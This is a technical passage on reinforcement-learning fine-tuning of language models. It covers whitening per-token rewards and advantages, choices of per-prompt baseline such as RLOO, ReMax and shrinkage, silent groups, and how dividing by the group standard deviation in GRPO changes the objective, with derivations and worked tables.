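Values of β from different papers can be compared only if the scale of the scores is known. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 and shifted the scores but did not scale them before subtracting the penalty. Their reward models' scores had standard deviations between 1.36 and 1.91 on the validation data, so the equivalent weight on whitened scores would be between 0.026 and 0.037, roughly three to seven times the weights in *Llama 2*. The comparison is rough because the validation summaries came from many different models, while a training run would compute the standard deviation s from its own policy's responses. Even within that study, the same β gives the penalty 40% more weight relative to the score with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model than with the largest one.

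### Whitening per-token rewards

Once the code has subtracted the penalty, each token has its own reward. For most tokens this is just the KL term for that token, while the last token also gets the score of the whole response. PPO code sometimes whitens all these rewards within a minibatch, the part of a batch that it uses for one gradient step. Huang and colleagues reproduce the function that Ziegler and colleagues used, which is equivalent to this:

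```
def whiten(v, shift_mean=True):
    m = v.mean()
    s = sqrt(v.var() + 1e-8)
    w = (v - m) / s
    return w if shift_mean else w + m
```

By default the output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With `shift_mean=False` the function adds the original mean back, so only the spread changes. The name is easy to misread, and the text of Huang and colleagues' paper describes the option backwards. Ziegler and colleagues' code uses `shift_mean=False` for rewards and the default for advantages.

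There is a good reason not to remove the mean from per-token rewards. A response's total reward is the sum over its T tokens, so subtracting m from each token gives

Σ (v_t − m) = Σ v_t − mT

With m = 0.01, subtracting the mean from every token's reward lowers the total by 1 for a 100-token response and by 2 for a 200-token response. The subtracted amount is not a valid baseline, because it depends on the length of the response, which the policy controls. Subtracting a positive mean penalizes every token. If the KL terms outweigh the scores, the mean is negative, and subtracting it rewards every token. Shifting only the final score avoids both effects, because it changes each response's total by the same amount regardless of length.

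Adding the mean back removes only part of the problem. With `shift_mean=False` the output for each token is

(v − m)/s + m = v/s + m(1 − 1/s)

and the second term is again a constant that every token receives. It vanishes only if m = 0 or s = 1. For example, take two summaries that both score 3, one with 40 tokens and one with 60, and ignore the KL terms. Of the 100 per-token rewards, 98 are zero and two are 3, so m = 0.06 and s = 0.42.

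| Treatment of the per-token rewards | Total, 40 tokens | Total, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| `whiten` with the mean removed | +1.43 | −1.43 |
| `whiten` with the mean added back | 3.83 | 2.17 |
| Division by s alone | 7.14 | 7.14 |

The reward model rates the two summaries equally, but both versions of `whiten` favor the shorter one, and only plain division favors neither. With the mean added back, each extra token is equivalent to losing about 0.035 points of raw score, so 20 extra tokens are equivalent to losing 0.7. The preference reverses if the mean is negative or if s is above 1.

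The function comes from Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on continuing a text in a given style, where this could not happen because every response had exactly 24 tokens. Subtracting m from each token took the same 24m from every response. The side effect appeared when people used the same code on responses of varying length.

"Reward centering" is also the name of a separate technique for continuing tasks, which never end. Subtracting a constant at every step is correct there, because all policies run forever and the constant can't favor one over another. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep a running estimate R̄ of the average reward per step, update it by R̄ ← R̄ + a(R − R̄), and subtract it from each reward. This makes values easier to learn. With a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, an average reward of r̄ adds r̄/(1 − γ) to the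 value of every state, and this large constant can hide the differences between states. On a queueing problem with γ = 0.99, the learned values were around 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), a version of the method improved PPO by an average of 8.5% on 15 simulated robotics tasks. The average improvement for another algorithm, SAC, was 158%, but it drops to about 7% when one swimming task is excluded. A language model's response does end, and Naik and colleagues warn against centering in such problems. In their example, an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

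### Whitening advantages

PPO then computes an advantage for each token from the rewards and the value function, usually with GAE, and commonly whitens these advantages over the minibatch. Here the code does remove the mean, and this has no comparable effect on length. Rewards add up over the response, so a constant in each of them accumulates with every token. An advantage only multiplies the gradient of its own token. Subtracting m from all of them changes the update for a response by

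−m Σ ∇log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) = −m ∇log π(y|x)

and this averages to zero by the baseline proof at the start. The argument needs a loss that gives every token the same weight, and a minibatch large enough that a single response has little influence on m.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation leaves the effective β unchanged when the KL penalty is part of the reward, but changes it when the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO.

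Whitening the advantages also cancels most earlier changes of scale. If every reward doubles and the value function has adapted, every advantage doubles, and whitening halves them again. Whitening the rewards first therefore has mainly indirect effects on the policy. It can change the balance with the KL penalty if it comes before the penalty, or add the per-token constant if it comes after. It also changes the size of the value function's targets.

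### Two ablations from 2023 and 2024

Huang and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with and without whitening the per-token rewards. The standard setup used a million sampled summaries per run, β = 0.05 and batches of 512, and GPT-3.5 judged the results against human-written summaries. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. When they compared summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about the same. Their PPO policies generally had higher win rates on longer summaries, so the difference in preference seems to be largely an effect of length. They published the whitening results as charts, without a table of win rates.

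The per-token constant could explain why the summaries became shorter. In these runs the whitening came after the KL penalty, so it didn't change the balance between the score and the penalty. The reference summaries average 0 by construction, and a successful policy scores above them. If its average reward stays positive after the KL penalty, and the per-token standard deviation is below 1 as in the example, `whiten` with the mean added back subtracts a fixed amount from each token's reward, so longer summaries lose more. This explanation rests only on arithmetic, and the ablation doesn't test it. A third set of runs could test it by dividing the rewards by s without subtracting the mean or adding it back.

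Zheng and colleagues studied stability in more detail, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model trained on 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. With plain PPO, the reward kept rising without a matching improvement in human and GPT-4 evaluations, because the policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. The policy's responses grew longer and more predictable at the same time, so Zheng and colleagues tracked length, predictability and KL divergence to compare the PPO variants.

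Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference to training, which is unsurprising because Adam already cancels most of a change in scale. Normalizing and clipping the rewards did make training steadier, and strict clipping of the advantages had a similar effect. But even with a clipping bound of δ = 0.3, the warning signs kept rising slowly, which suggests that clipping only delayed the collapse. Looser bounds led to higher rewards later in training, though Zheng and colleagues cautioned that this did not mean better responses. Among the constraints they tried, only a penalty on the KL divergence or on the policy's entropy kept training stable for long. They also found that reward, advantage and value clipping interfered with each other in some combinations, and advised against mixing them.

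Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips scores using a historical mean and variance, then applies the KL penalty. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. In comparisons with the starting model on English prompts about harmlessness, human judges preferred PPO-max's responses 62% of the time and the starting model's 5% of the time. The recipe also made several other changes, including training the value function in advance, so these results don't show how much normalization contributed.

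Both sets of comparisons used models of at most 7 billion parameters and PPO with a value function. Methods that compare several responses to the same prompt make part of the choice irrelevant. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) normalized each reward model's scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation from 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts, so that comparisons between reward models would not depend on their scales. It then trained policies with GRPO and with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For RLOO, with r̄₋ᵢ for that average,

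(rᵢ − m₀)/s₀ − (r̄₋ᵢ − m₀)/s₀ = (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)/s₀

The fixed mean cancels and only the scale remains. GRPO also divides by the group standard deviation, which cancels s₀ as well.

No pooled statistic can correct differences in scale between prompts. One reward model in the same study was the ground-truth reward multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. It ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly, but dividing every score by the same s₀ left the score differences on those prompts a thousand times too small compared with the rest.

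## Choosing a baseline for each prompt

A batch mean leaves the differences between prompts in the advantages, where they act as noise. Removing them takes a separate baseline b for each prompt. If every response had a gradient of the same length, the noise would depend only on the average squared advantage, which splits into two parts when b is independent of the response:

E[(R − b)²] = Var(R) + E[(b − μ)²]

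Here μ is the policy's expected reward on the prompt. The first part comes from sampling responses at random, and no baseline can reduce it. The second part is the error of b as an estimate of μ, so most methods in use are different ways of estimating μ.

| Baseline | Formula | Extra cost | Bias in the gradient | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value function | V(x) | a second network | none at λ = 1 | poor predictions on new prompts |
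| Greedy response (ReMax) | R(x, ŷ) | one extra response per prompt | none | one response stands in for the mean |
| Running estimate | v(x), updated at each visit | one stored number per prompt | none | out-of-date rewards |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | mean of the other G − 1 rewards | several responses per prompt | none | small groups |
| Group mean | mean of all G rewards | several responses per prompt | a factor of (G − 1)/G | small groups |
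| Shrinkage | mix of leave-one-out and batch mean | same as leave-one-out | none | prompts that differ widely |
| Variance-minimizing | mean weighted by squared gradient length | a gradient for each response | none if independent of the response | noisy weights |

### Baselines that don't need a group

PPO's value function is the most resource-intensive baseline. *Back to Basics* counts up to four models in memory during PPO training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. *Shrinking the Variance* adds that the value network has its own hyperparameters and needs careful tuning. But it can give each token a different baseline, whereas the other methods normally use one number for the whole response.

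ReMax, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the value network with one extra response per prompt. This response is greedy, meaning it takes the most probable token at every step, and its reward is subtracted from that of the sampled response. The greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. But its reward can be far from the mean reward μ, especially with 0/1 rewards. If the greedy response is correct, the baseline is 1, so a correct sample gets an advantage of 0 and a wrong one gets −1. The average squared advantage is then 1 − p, where p is the probability that a sample is correct, compared with p(1 − p) if the baseline were exactly μ. At p = 0.7 these are 0.30 and 0.21. The policy also doesn't train on the greedy response, so with one sample per prompt, half the generation is used only for the baseline.

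A running estimate of each prompt's mean reward takes almost no compute or memory. The code stores a number v(x) for each prompt and updates it after each visit by v ← v + a(R − v), where R is the reward and a is the step size. The stored value depends only on earlier samples, so subtracting it from the current reward adds no bias to the gradient estimate. With a = 0.1 and an unchanging policy, the error variance of v(x) settles at a/(2 − a), or about 5%, of the reward variance. A leave-one-out baseline needs 20 responses per prompt to match that.

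But the policy changes, and visits to one prompt can be far apart. With 17,000 prompts and 64 in each batch, each prompt comes up about every 266 steps. At a = 0.1, the estimate needs seven visits, or nearly 1,900 steps, to close half the gap to the prompt's current average reward. Single-stream Policy Optimization, which trains on one response per prompt, therefore discounts old rewards more heavily when the policy has changed more.

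### Leave-one-out and the group mean

The other responses in a group provide an estimate of μ under the current policy. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, which *Back to Basics* credits to Kool and colleagues (2019), uses their mean reward as the baseline for response i:

b₋ᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ Rⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ i

To see that this adds no bias, hold the other G − 1 responses fixed. Then b₋ᵢ is a constant, while yᵢ is still an independent sample from the policy, so the baseline proof applies:

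E[b₋ᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x) | the other responses] = b₋ᵢ ∇1 = 0

This holds for any set of other responses, so it also holds on average over them.

The plain group mean R̄ includes Rᵢ. Writing it as a mix of Rᵢ and the leave-one-out mean shows how much this matters:

R̄ = (Rᵢ + (G − 1) b₋ᵢ)/G

Rᵢ − R̄ = ((G − 1)/G)(Rᵢ − b₋ᵢ)

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the expected gradient keeps its direction. For a group with scores of 7, 5, 4 and 0, the mean is 4 and the factor is 3/4:

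| Score | Minus the group mean | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +3 | 3.00 | +4.00 |
| 5 | +1 | 3.67 | +1.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −4 | 5.33 | −5.33 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the same identity and conclude that the constant only rescales the learning rate. Adam mostly cancels such a constant, and *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same for AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

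The constant (G − 1)/G matters in two cases. The first is when the KL penalty is outside the reward. The group mean shrinks the advantages but not the penalty, so the penalty becomes G/(G − 1) times heavier relative to the reward. That makes it 14% heavier at G = 8 and twice as heavy at G = 2. The second is when group sizes differ between prompts, for instance because the code drops responses that timed out. The constant is then 0.50 for a group of two and 0.94 for a group of sixteen, so the group mean gives the first prompt about half the weight of the second. Leave-one-out avoids both problems.

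The proof also assumes that the reward of one response doesn't depend on the others. Some reward rules break this assumption, such as a diversity bonus that deducts points from duplicate answers. If response k duplicates response j, it lowers j's reward as well as its own. The leave-one-out baseline for k then falls, which gives back part of the deduction. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) corrects this by recomputing every other reward as if k were absent:

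A_k = r_k − (1/(G − 1)) Σ rⱼ⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ + α Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ⁽⁻ᵏ⁾), with both sums over j ≠ k

The last sum is the effect of response k on the rewards of the rest of the group. Setting α = 0 ignores that effect, and setting α = 1 follows the gradient of the group's total reward. Ordinary leave-one-out corresponds to α = −1/(G − 1), which credits a response for lowering the other responses' rewards.

### How large a group needs to be

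Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared the leave-one-out gradient with one that uses the exact μ as its baseline. They wrote the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, with the same pairwise term that appears in pairwise PPO. Such an average is a U-statistic, and standard theory splits its error into two parts. The larger part equals the error with the exact μ and falls as 1/G. The rest comes from estimating μ and falls as 1/G².

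For the two-response prompt from the start, with G samples, 0/1 rewards and the exact baseline μ = p, the gradient estimate has variance p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²/G. Leave-one-out adds 2p²(1 − p)²/(G(G − 1)). At p = 0.9 and G = 8, these terms are 0.0072 and 0.0003, so knowing μ exactly would hardly improve on leave-one-out. At p = 0.5 and G = 2, they are 0 and 0.0625, while using no baseline gives a variance of 0.031, half that of leave-one-out. At the same p, the two methods tie at G = 3, and leave-one-out is better from G = 4. Two samples therefore give a poor baseline when the rewards are already close to zero, but with rewards of 10 and 11 that baseline would still be far better than none.

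Larger groups mean fewer prompts if the total number of responses N is fixed. Let A measure how much the true gradient varies between prompts, C the error that remains even with the exact baseline, and D the extra error from estimating μ. The total error of the batch gradient is then

(1/N)(A·G + C + D/(G − 1))

and the best group size is 1 + √(D/A). N doesn't affect this optimum, which fits Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the best group size doesn't depend on the training budget. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates the group size from data with a formula of this form. For two-response prompts that share one parameter and have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best size is 4.5. That is far below the 64 that Zhou and colleagues cite from DeepSeekMath, the project that introduced GRPO, but the toy calculation can't settle the value for a real model.

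### Borrowing information from other prompts

Leave-one-out treats each prompt as if the rest of the batch held no information about it. With four responses per prompt, three 0/1 rewards are all it has for estimating a success rate. *Shrinking the Variance* moves this estimate part of the way toward the mean of the other prompts, b̄:

b = (1 − w) b₋ᵢ + w b̄

The best weight w is close to v/(v + s), where v is the average error variance of the leave-one-out means and s is the variance of the true expected rewards across prompts. The code estimates both from the other prompts in the batch, so the baseline b remains independent of the response and the gradient stays unbiased.

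If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then s = 1/12 and the average reward variance within a prompt is 1/6. With four responses per prompt, v = 1/18 and the weight is about 0.4. Using this weight cuts the baseline's squared error by 40%, but the average squared advantage falls by only 10% because most of the noise in the advantages comes from the response's own reward. With sixteen responses, the average squared advantage falls by less than 1%.

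The experiments used 64 questions per batch and four responses to each, the setting in which shrinkage should help most. On Qwen2.5 mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, *Shrinking the Variance* reports lower gradient variance and better benchmark results than with RLOO. The method needs no extra responses or hyperparameters, so it is a reasonable default for small groups. When a reward model has large per-prompt offsets, s is large and the baseline stays close to plain leave-one-out.

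### The variance-minimizing baseline

All these methods aim at μ, which is generally not the baseline with the least variance. To derive that baseline, write g for ∇log π(y|x). The average gradient doesn't depend on b, so minimizing the variance means minimizing E[(R − b)²‖g‖²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[‖g‖² R]/E[‖g‖²]

This formula requires the length of each response's own gradient, whereas training code normally computes one gradient summed over many responses. *Shrinking the Variance* gives the extra computation as the reason that most methods use μ instead.

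Response length can stand in for ‖g‖² and takes less computation. If the gradients of individual tokens have similar lengths and mostly unrelated directions, ‖g‖² grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the baseline is roughly the mean reward weighted by response length. Suppose three correct responses with reward 1 have 100 tokens each, and a wrong one with reward 0 has 700. The plain mean reward is 0.75, but the length-weighted mean is 0.30. In practice, the code should leave the response it is scoring out of the baseline, because the weights depend on that response too.

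Zhou and colleagues prove that, for large groups, the group baseline has the least error of any baseline that depends only on the prompt, but they assume that squared gradient length and reward are uncorrelated. They support this assumption by pointing to the success of PPO and similar methods, which is weak evidence because a method can work well without the best possible baseline. The two-response prompt violates the assumption except at p = 0.5. Experiments are needed to show whether real language models violate it enough to justify computing a better baseline.

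### The 2024 experiments with RLOO

*Back to Basics* argued for RLOO on practical grounds when PPO was the standard method. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues. GPT-4 then compared each model's outputs with the original completions in the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

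| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | leave-one-out | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | leave-one-out | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | average of all past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | learned, per token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | learned, with GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The two middle rows are the most useful for judging a learned baseline. REINFORCE subtracted a single average over all prompts and still did slightly better than the vanilla policy gradient with its learned baseline. RLOO did better still, but it trained on two or four responses per prompt, so some of its lead may come from the extra data. More responses didn't always help, since two did better than four for Pythia on HH.

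The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO on Llama probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. The table is still good evidence that a policy can train well without a value network, but it doesn't reliably show how much a well-tuned PPO would lose by. Later comparisons of RLOO and ReMax with REINFORCE++, which uses batch statistics, change the scaling as well as the baseline.

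### Silent groups

With 0/1 rewards, a group baseline has an obvious weakness. If all G responses are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The probability of such a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 responses per prompt, the probability that all of them get the same reward is 66% for a prompt with success rate p = 0.05 and under 1% for one with p = 0.5. Raising G to 32 lowers the first probability to 19% but requires generating four times as many responses. If p is exactly 0 or 1, the rewards are identical at any group size.

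Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The formula gives these shares:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight from the logged attempts gave 43%, which agrees well with the formula. About 11% of the problems had solve rates of exactly 0 or 1, and these give no gradient at any group size. The figures are for one fixed model. In a training run, the share would be different and would change as the policy improves.

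A larger group is more likely to contain different rewards, but the same number of responses makes fewer groups. Based on the Big-Math figures, 1,000 responses would produce roughly 100 mixed groups at G = 4, 70 at G = 8 and 40 at G = 16. A higher share of mixed groups is therefore not a sufficient reason to choose a large group size.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a 2025 training recipe, keeps the group size the same and replaces silent groups, whose responses are all correct or all wrong. It generates responses to more prompts than it needs and discards the silent groups, continuing until the batch is full of mixed ones. When 44% of groups are silent, DAPO has to generate about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds. The number of extra groups tends to rise during training, as more prompts get only correct answers. In DAPO's training log, the share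 of such prompts rose and then leveled off below 100%.

Baselines that use rewards from outside the group still produce a gradient when every response in the group gets the same reward. With the shrinkage weight of 0.4 and a batch mean of 0.5, every response in an all-wrong group has a baseline of 0.2 and an advantage of −0.2. The update makes those wrong answers less probable but has no right answer to reinforce. Leave-one-out produces no gradient for groups with equal rewards, but its larger advantages in mixed groups compensate, so the expected gradient is not reduced. However, updates from hard and easy prompts become rare and large.

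### The claim that group-relative advantages are biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, drew a different conclusion from the same facts. They argued that the accuracy of an advantage matters only in mixed groups, because silent groups produce no gradient. They proved that in mixed groups the group-mean advantage is, on average, lower than the true advantage R − p when p is below 0.5 and higher when p is above 0.5. In the first version, from January 2026, they presented this as a fundamental flaw that makes the model learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones.

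A mixed group of G responses contains at least one correct response, so its mean reward is at least 1/G. If the prompt's success rate p is below 1/G, the group mean is always too high and the advantage is always too low. Yang and colleagues show that, for groups of two to eight responses and evenly spread success rates, the advantage is too low more than 78% of the time on prompts with p below 0.25.

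The case of G = 2 and p = 0.1 shows the effect and also why it cancels.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Group mean, in a mixed group | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out, in a mixed group | +1 | −1 |
| Either baseline, in a silent group | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the group is mixed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out, averaged over all groups | +0.9 | −0.1 |
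| Group mean, averaged over all groups | +0.45 | −0.05 |

With two responses per prompt and a 10% success rate, a correct response has a wrong partner 90% of the time, so its average leave-one-out advantage is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A wrong response has a correct partner 10% of the time, so its average is −0.1. Both averages equal the true advantages. Using the group mean as the baseline halves them, because it scales the advantage by (G − 1)/G, which is 1/2 when G = 2. These averages include the zeros from groups where both responses get the same reward, and leaving those zeros out creates the bias.

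The word "underestimates" is also misleading for wrong responses, because it suggests that the model learns too little from a hard prompt. In a mixed group, the group mean gives a wrong response an advantage of −0.5 when the true advantage is −0.1. This estimate is too low, but it pushes the model away from the wrong answer five times as strongly as it should. A revised version of the paper limits the claim to mixed groups and states that the baseline is unbiased when silent groups are included.

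The conditional result still matters if the training code conditions on mixed groups, which depends on how the code replaces silent ones. Suppose two equally common prompts have p = 0.5 and p = 0.05, with G = 8. Their groups are mixed 99% and 34% of the time. If the code replaces a silent group with a group for a new, randomly chosen prompt, as DAPO does, about three quarters of the kept groups come from the easier prompt. The hard prompt appears less often, but its kept groups have a correspondingly larger average gradient. If the code doesn't divide by a standard deviation, the total update points in the same direction as it would without replacement and is larger by a factor common to all prompts.

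If the code instead redraws responses to the same prompt until the group is mixed, both prompts contribute the same number of groups. This changes the objective, because the hard prompt gets almost three times its original weight relative to the easier one. Unbiasedness also depends on leaving the advantages unchanged, because clipping them or applying any other nonlinear function breaks the cancellation between large values in mixed groups and zeros in silent ones.

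Yang and colleagues' remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), tracks the policy's recent success rate C across batches. It multiplies each advantage in a group with mean reward p̂ by a constant times exp(±|p̂ − C|). The sign is positive for correct responses to harder prompts (p̂ below C) and for wrong responses to easier prompts (p̂ above C), and negative for the rest.

They added it to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, another group-based method, on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and the average over two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. Replacing the tracked success rate with a fixed value of 0.5 gave 47.8, so more than half of that gain didn't depend on the training history.

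HA-DW changes the relative weight of the prompts, which could explain these gains even if the original gradient was unbiased. Suppose C is 0.5 and the constant is 1. On a prompt with a group mean of 0.25, the advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 become +0.96 and −0.19. On a prompt with a group mean of 0.75, +0.25 and −0.75 become +0.19 and −0.96. In both cases the gap between a right and a wrong answer grows from 1 to 1.16, while at a group mean of 0.5 it stays at 1. HA-DW therefore gives hard and easy prompts more weight relative to those in the middle.

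## What dividing by the group standard deviation changes

Shao and colleagues introduced the GRPO advantage in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Every token of response i gets the same value:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄)/σ, with σ² = (1/G) Σ (Rⱼ − R̄)²

Subtracting the group mean does not change the objective, but dividing by the group standard deviation σ can change it when σ differs between prompts. For 0/1 rewards, we can calculate the size of the change exactly.

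### The update from k correct responses out of G

If k of the G responses are correct, the group mean is k/G. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance is the mean minus the squared mean:

σ² = k/G − (k/G)² = k(G − k)/G², and σ = √(k(G − k))/G

After centering, a correct response has the advantage (G − k)/G and a wrong one −k/G. Write s̄₊ for the average of ∇log π over the correct responses and s̄₋ for the average over the wrong ones. Without the division, the update for the prompt is

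(1/G) [k · ((G − k)/G) s̄₊ − (G − k) · (k/G) s̄₋] = (k(G − k)/G²)(s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Dividing every advantage by σ turns this into σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋). Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any group size and any number of parameters, as long as clipping has not yet affected the update. The contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the direction that makes correct responses more probable and wrong ones less probable, and the coefficient in front of it is σ with the division and σ² without it. For groups of eight:

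| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Coefficient with division, σ | Coefficient without, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A single correct response among eight has an advantage of 2.65, while each of the four correct responses in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Those four advantages add up to 4, so the even split has the larger coefficient.

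### Which prompts gain weight

Liu and colleagues call the effect of the division a "question-level difficulty bias". They say that questions that are too easy or too hard have a low standard deviation and so get higher weights during policy updates. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, also describes the division as up-weighting groups whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

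Both descriptions are correct as comparisons of the same group with and without the division, but they do not mean that very easy and very hard prompts get the largest updates. An even split of correct and incorrect responses has the largest coefficient in both cases. A group with one correct response out of eight has 0.44 times that coefficient without the division and 0.66 times with it, so the division raises the lopsided group's relative weight by about half.

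Bay and Yearick also give a weight that does peak at the extremes, 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. This weight multiplies each small gain in success rate, while the coefficient multiplies the contrast between responses. The two differ because the same change in parameters usually moves the success rate less near 0 or 1. In the two-response prompt used earlier, the slope of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.05. Multiplying slope by weight gives 0.50 and 0.22, so the prompt at p = 0.5 again gets the larger update.

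Bay and Yearick describe the coefficient as the length of the update, which holds in their one-parameter example because the contrast there always equals 1. In a large model, the length also depends on the contrast, which is noisier when one side of it comes from a single response. Suppose that all the responses' gradients have length ℓ and are orthogonal to each other. The squared length of the update is then ℓ²/G² times the sum of the squared advantages. Division makes that sum equal to G in every mixed group, so every mixed group's update has the same length, ℓ/√G, although more of the update is noise in a lopsided group. Without division, the length is σℓ/√G.

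### The objective for large groups

As the group grows, the averages in the contrast approach their expected values. Averaging ∇log π over correct responses means summing π∇log π = ∇π over them and dividing by their total probability p, which gives ∇p/p. The same calculation for wrong responses gives −∇p/(1 − p). The contrast therefore approaches

∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/(p(1 − p))

Meanwhile σ² approaches p(1 − p). Without division, the update is σ² times the contrast, which is ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. With division, it is σ times the contrast:

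∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

GRPO with large groups therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derived this result independently. Some months earlier, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) showed that GRPO with a checker amounts to a contrastive loss with adaptive weights and raises the success rate above the reference model's.

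Statisticians have long used the arcsine transform to even out the noise in observed proportions. The observed success rate p̂ in a group has variance p(1 − p)/G, which is largest at p = 0.5. The variance of 2 arcsin √p̂ is about 1/G unless p is too close to 0 or 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note the connection between this transform and dividing by the group standard deviation, but leave open whether it makes training more stable.

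The two objectives weight the same gain differently. Raising a prompt's success rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.05 to p and 0.100 to 2 arcsin √p. Raising it from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, also adds 0.05 to p but adds 0.192 to 2 arcsin √p. A change in shared parameters can therefore raise one objective and lower the other. Suppose it lifts prompt A from 5% to 10% and lowers prompt B from 58% to 50%. The average success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but the arcsine objective rises because A's gain of 0.192 exceeds B's loss of 0.161.

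If the prompts don't compete, the choice makes no difference to the final goal. Both functions increase with p, so a policy that answered every prompt correctly every time would maximize both. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer any other increasing function over p itself. They compare the choice to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where neither is always better. They also concede that it is hard to predict how the choice affects the path of training when there are many prompts, and real training runs stop long before the policy solves every prompt.

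### Small groups weaken the difficulty weighting

The arcsine objective is a limit, and typical groups of 8 or 16 are some way from it. Davis and Recht give a formula for the exact average update at any group size. Take one response, and let s be the number of correct responses among the other G − 1. If this response is correct, the group has s + 1 correct responses, and if it is wrong, the group has s. The difference between its advantages in these two cases is

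φ(s) = √((G − s − 1)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(G − s))

Once s is fixed, the advantage for a wrong answer acts as a baseline, so the response contributes φ(s)∇p on average. Averaging φ(s) over the possible values of s gives W(p), the weight that the division puts on ∇p. With 0/1 rewards, the expected update for a single prompt therefore still points along ∇p, and dividing by σ only rescales it by an amount that depends on p.

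For groups of two or three responses, W(p) is the same for every prompt. All mixed groups of two have σ = 0.5, and all mixed groups of three have σ = 0.47, so the division acts like a change of learning rate and the objective is still the average success rate. W(p) varies with a prompt's difficulty only in groups of four or more. The table compares the weights on ∇p for prompts with 5% and 50% success rates.

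| Group size | 2 or 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W(0.05)/W(0.5) | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.29 |

When the code divides by σ, group size therefore affects the objective as well as the noise. Going from 8 responses to 16 shifts the objective toward hard and easy prompts. Without the division, group size doesn't change the prompts' relative weights.

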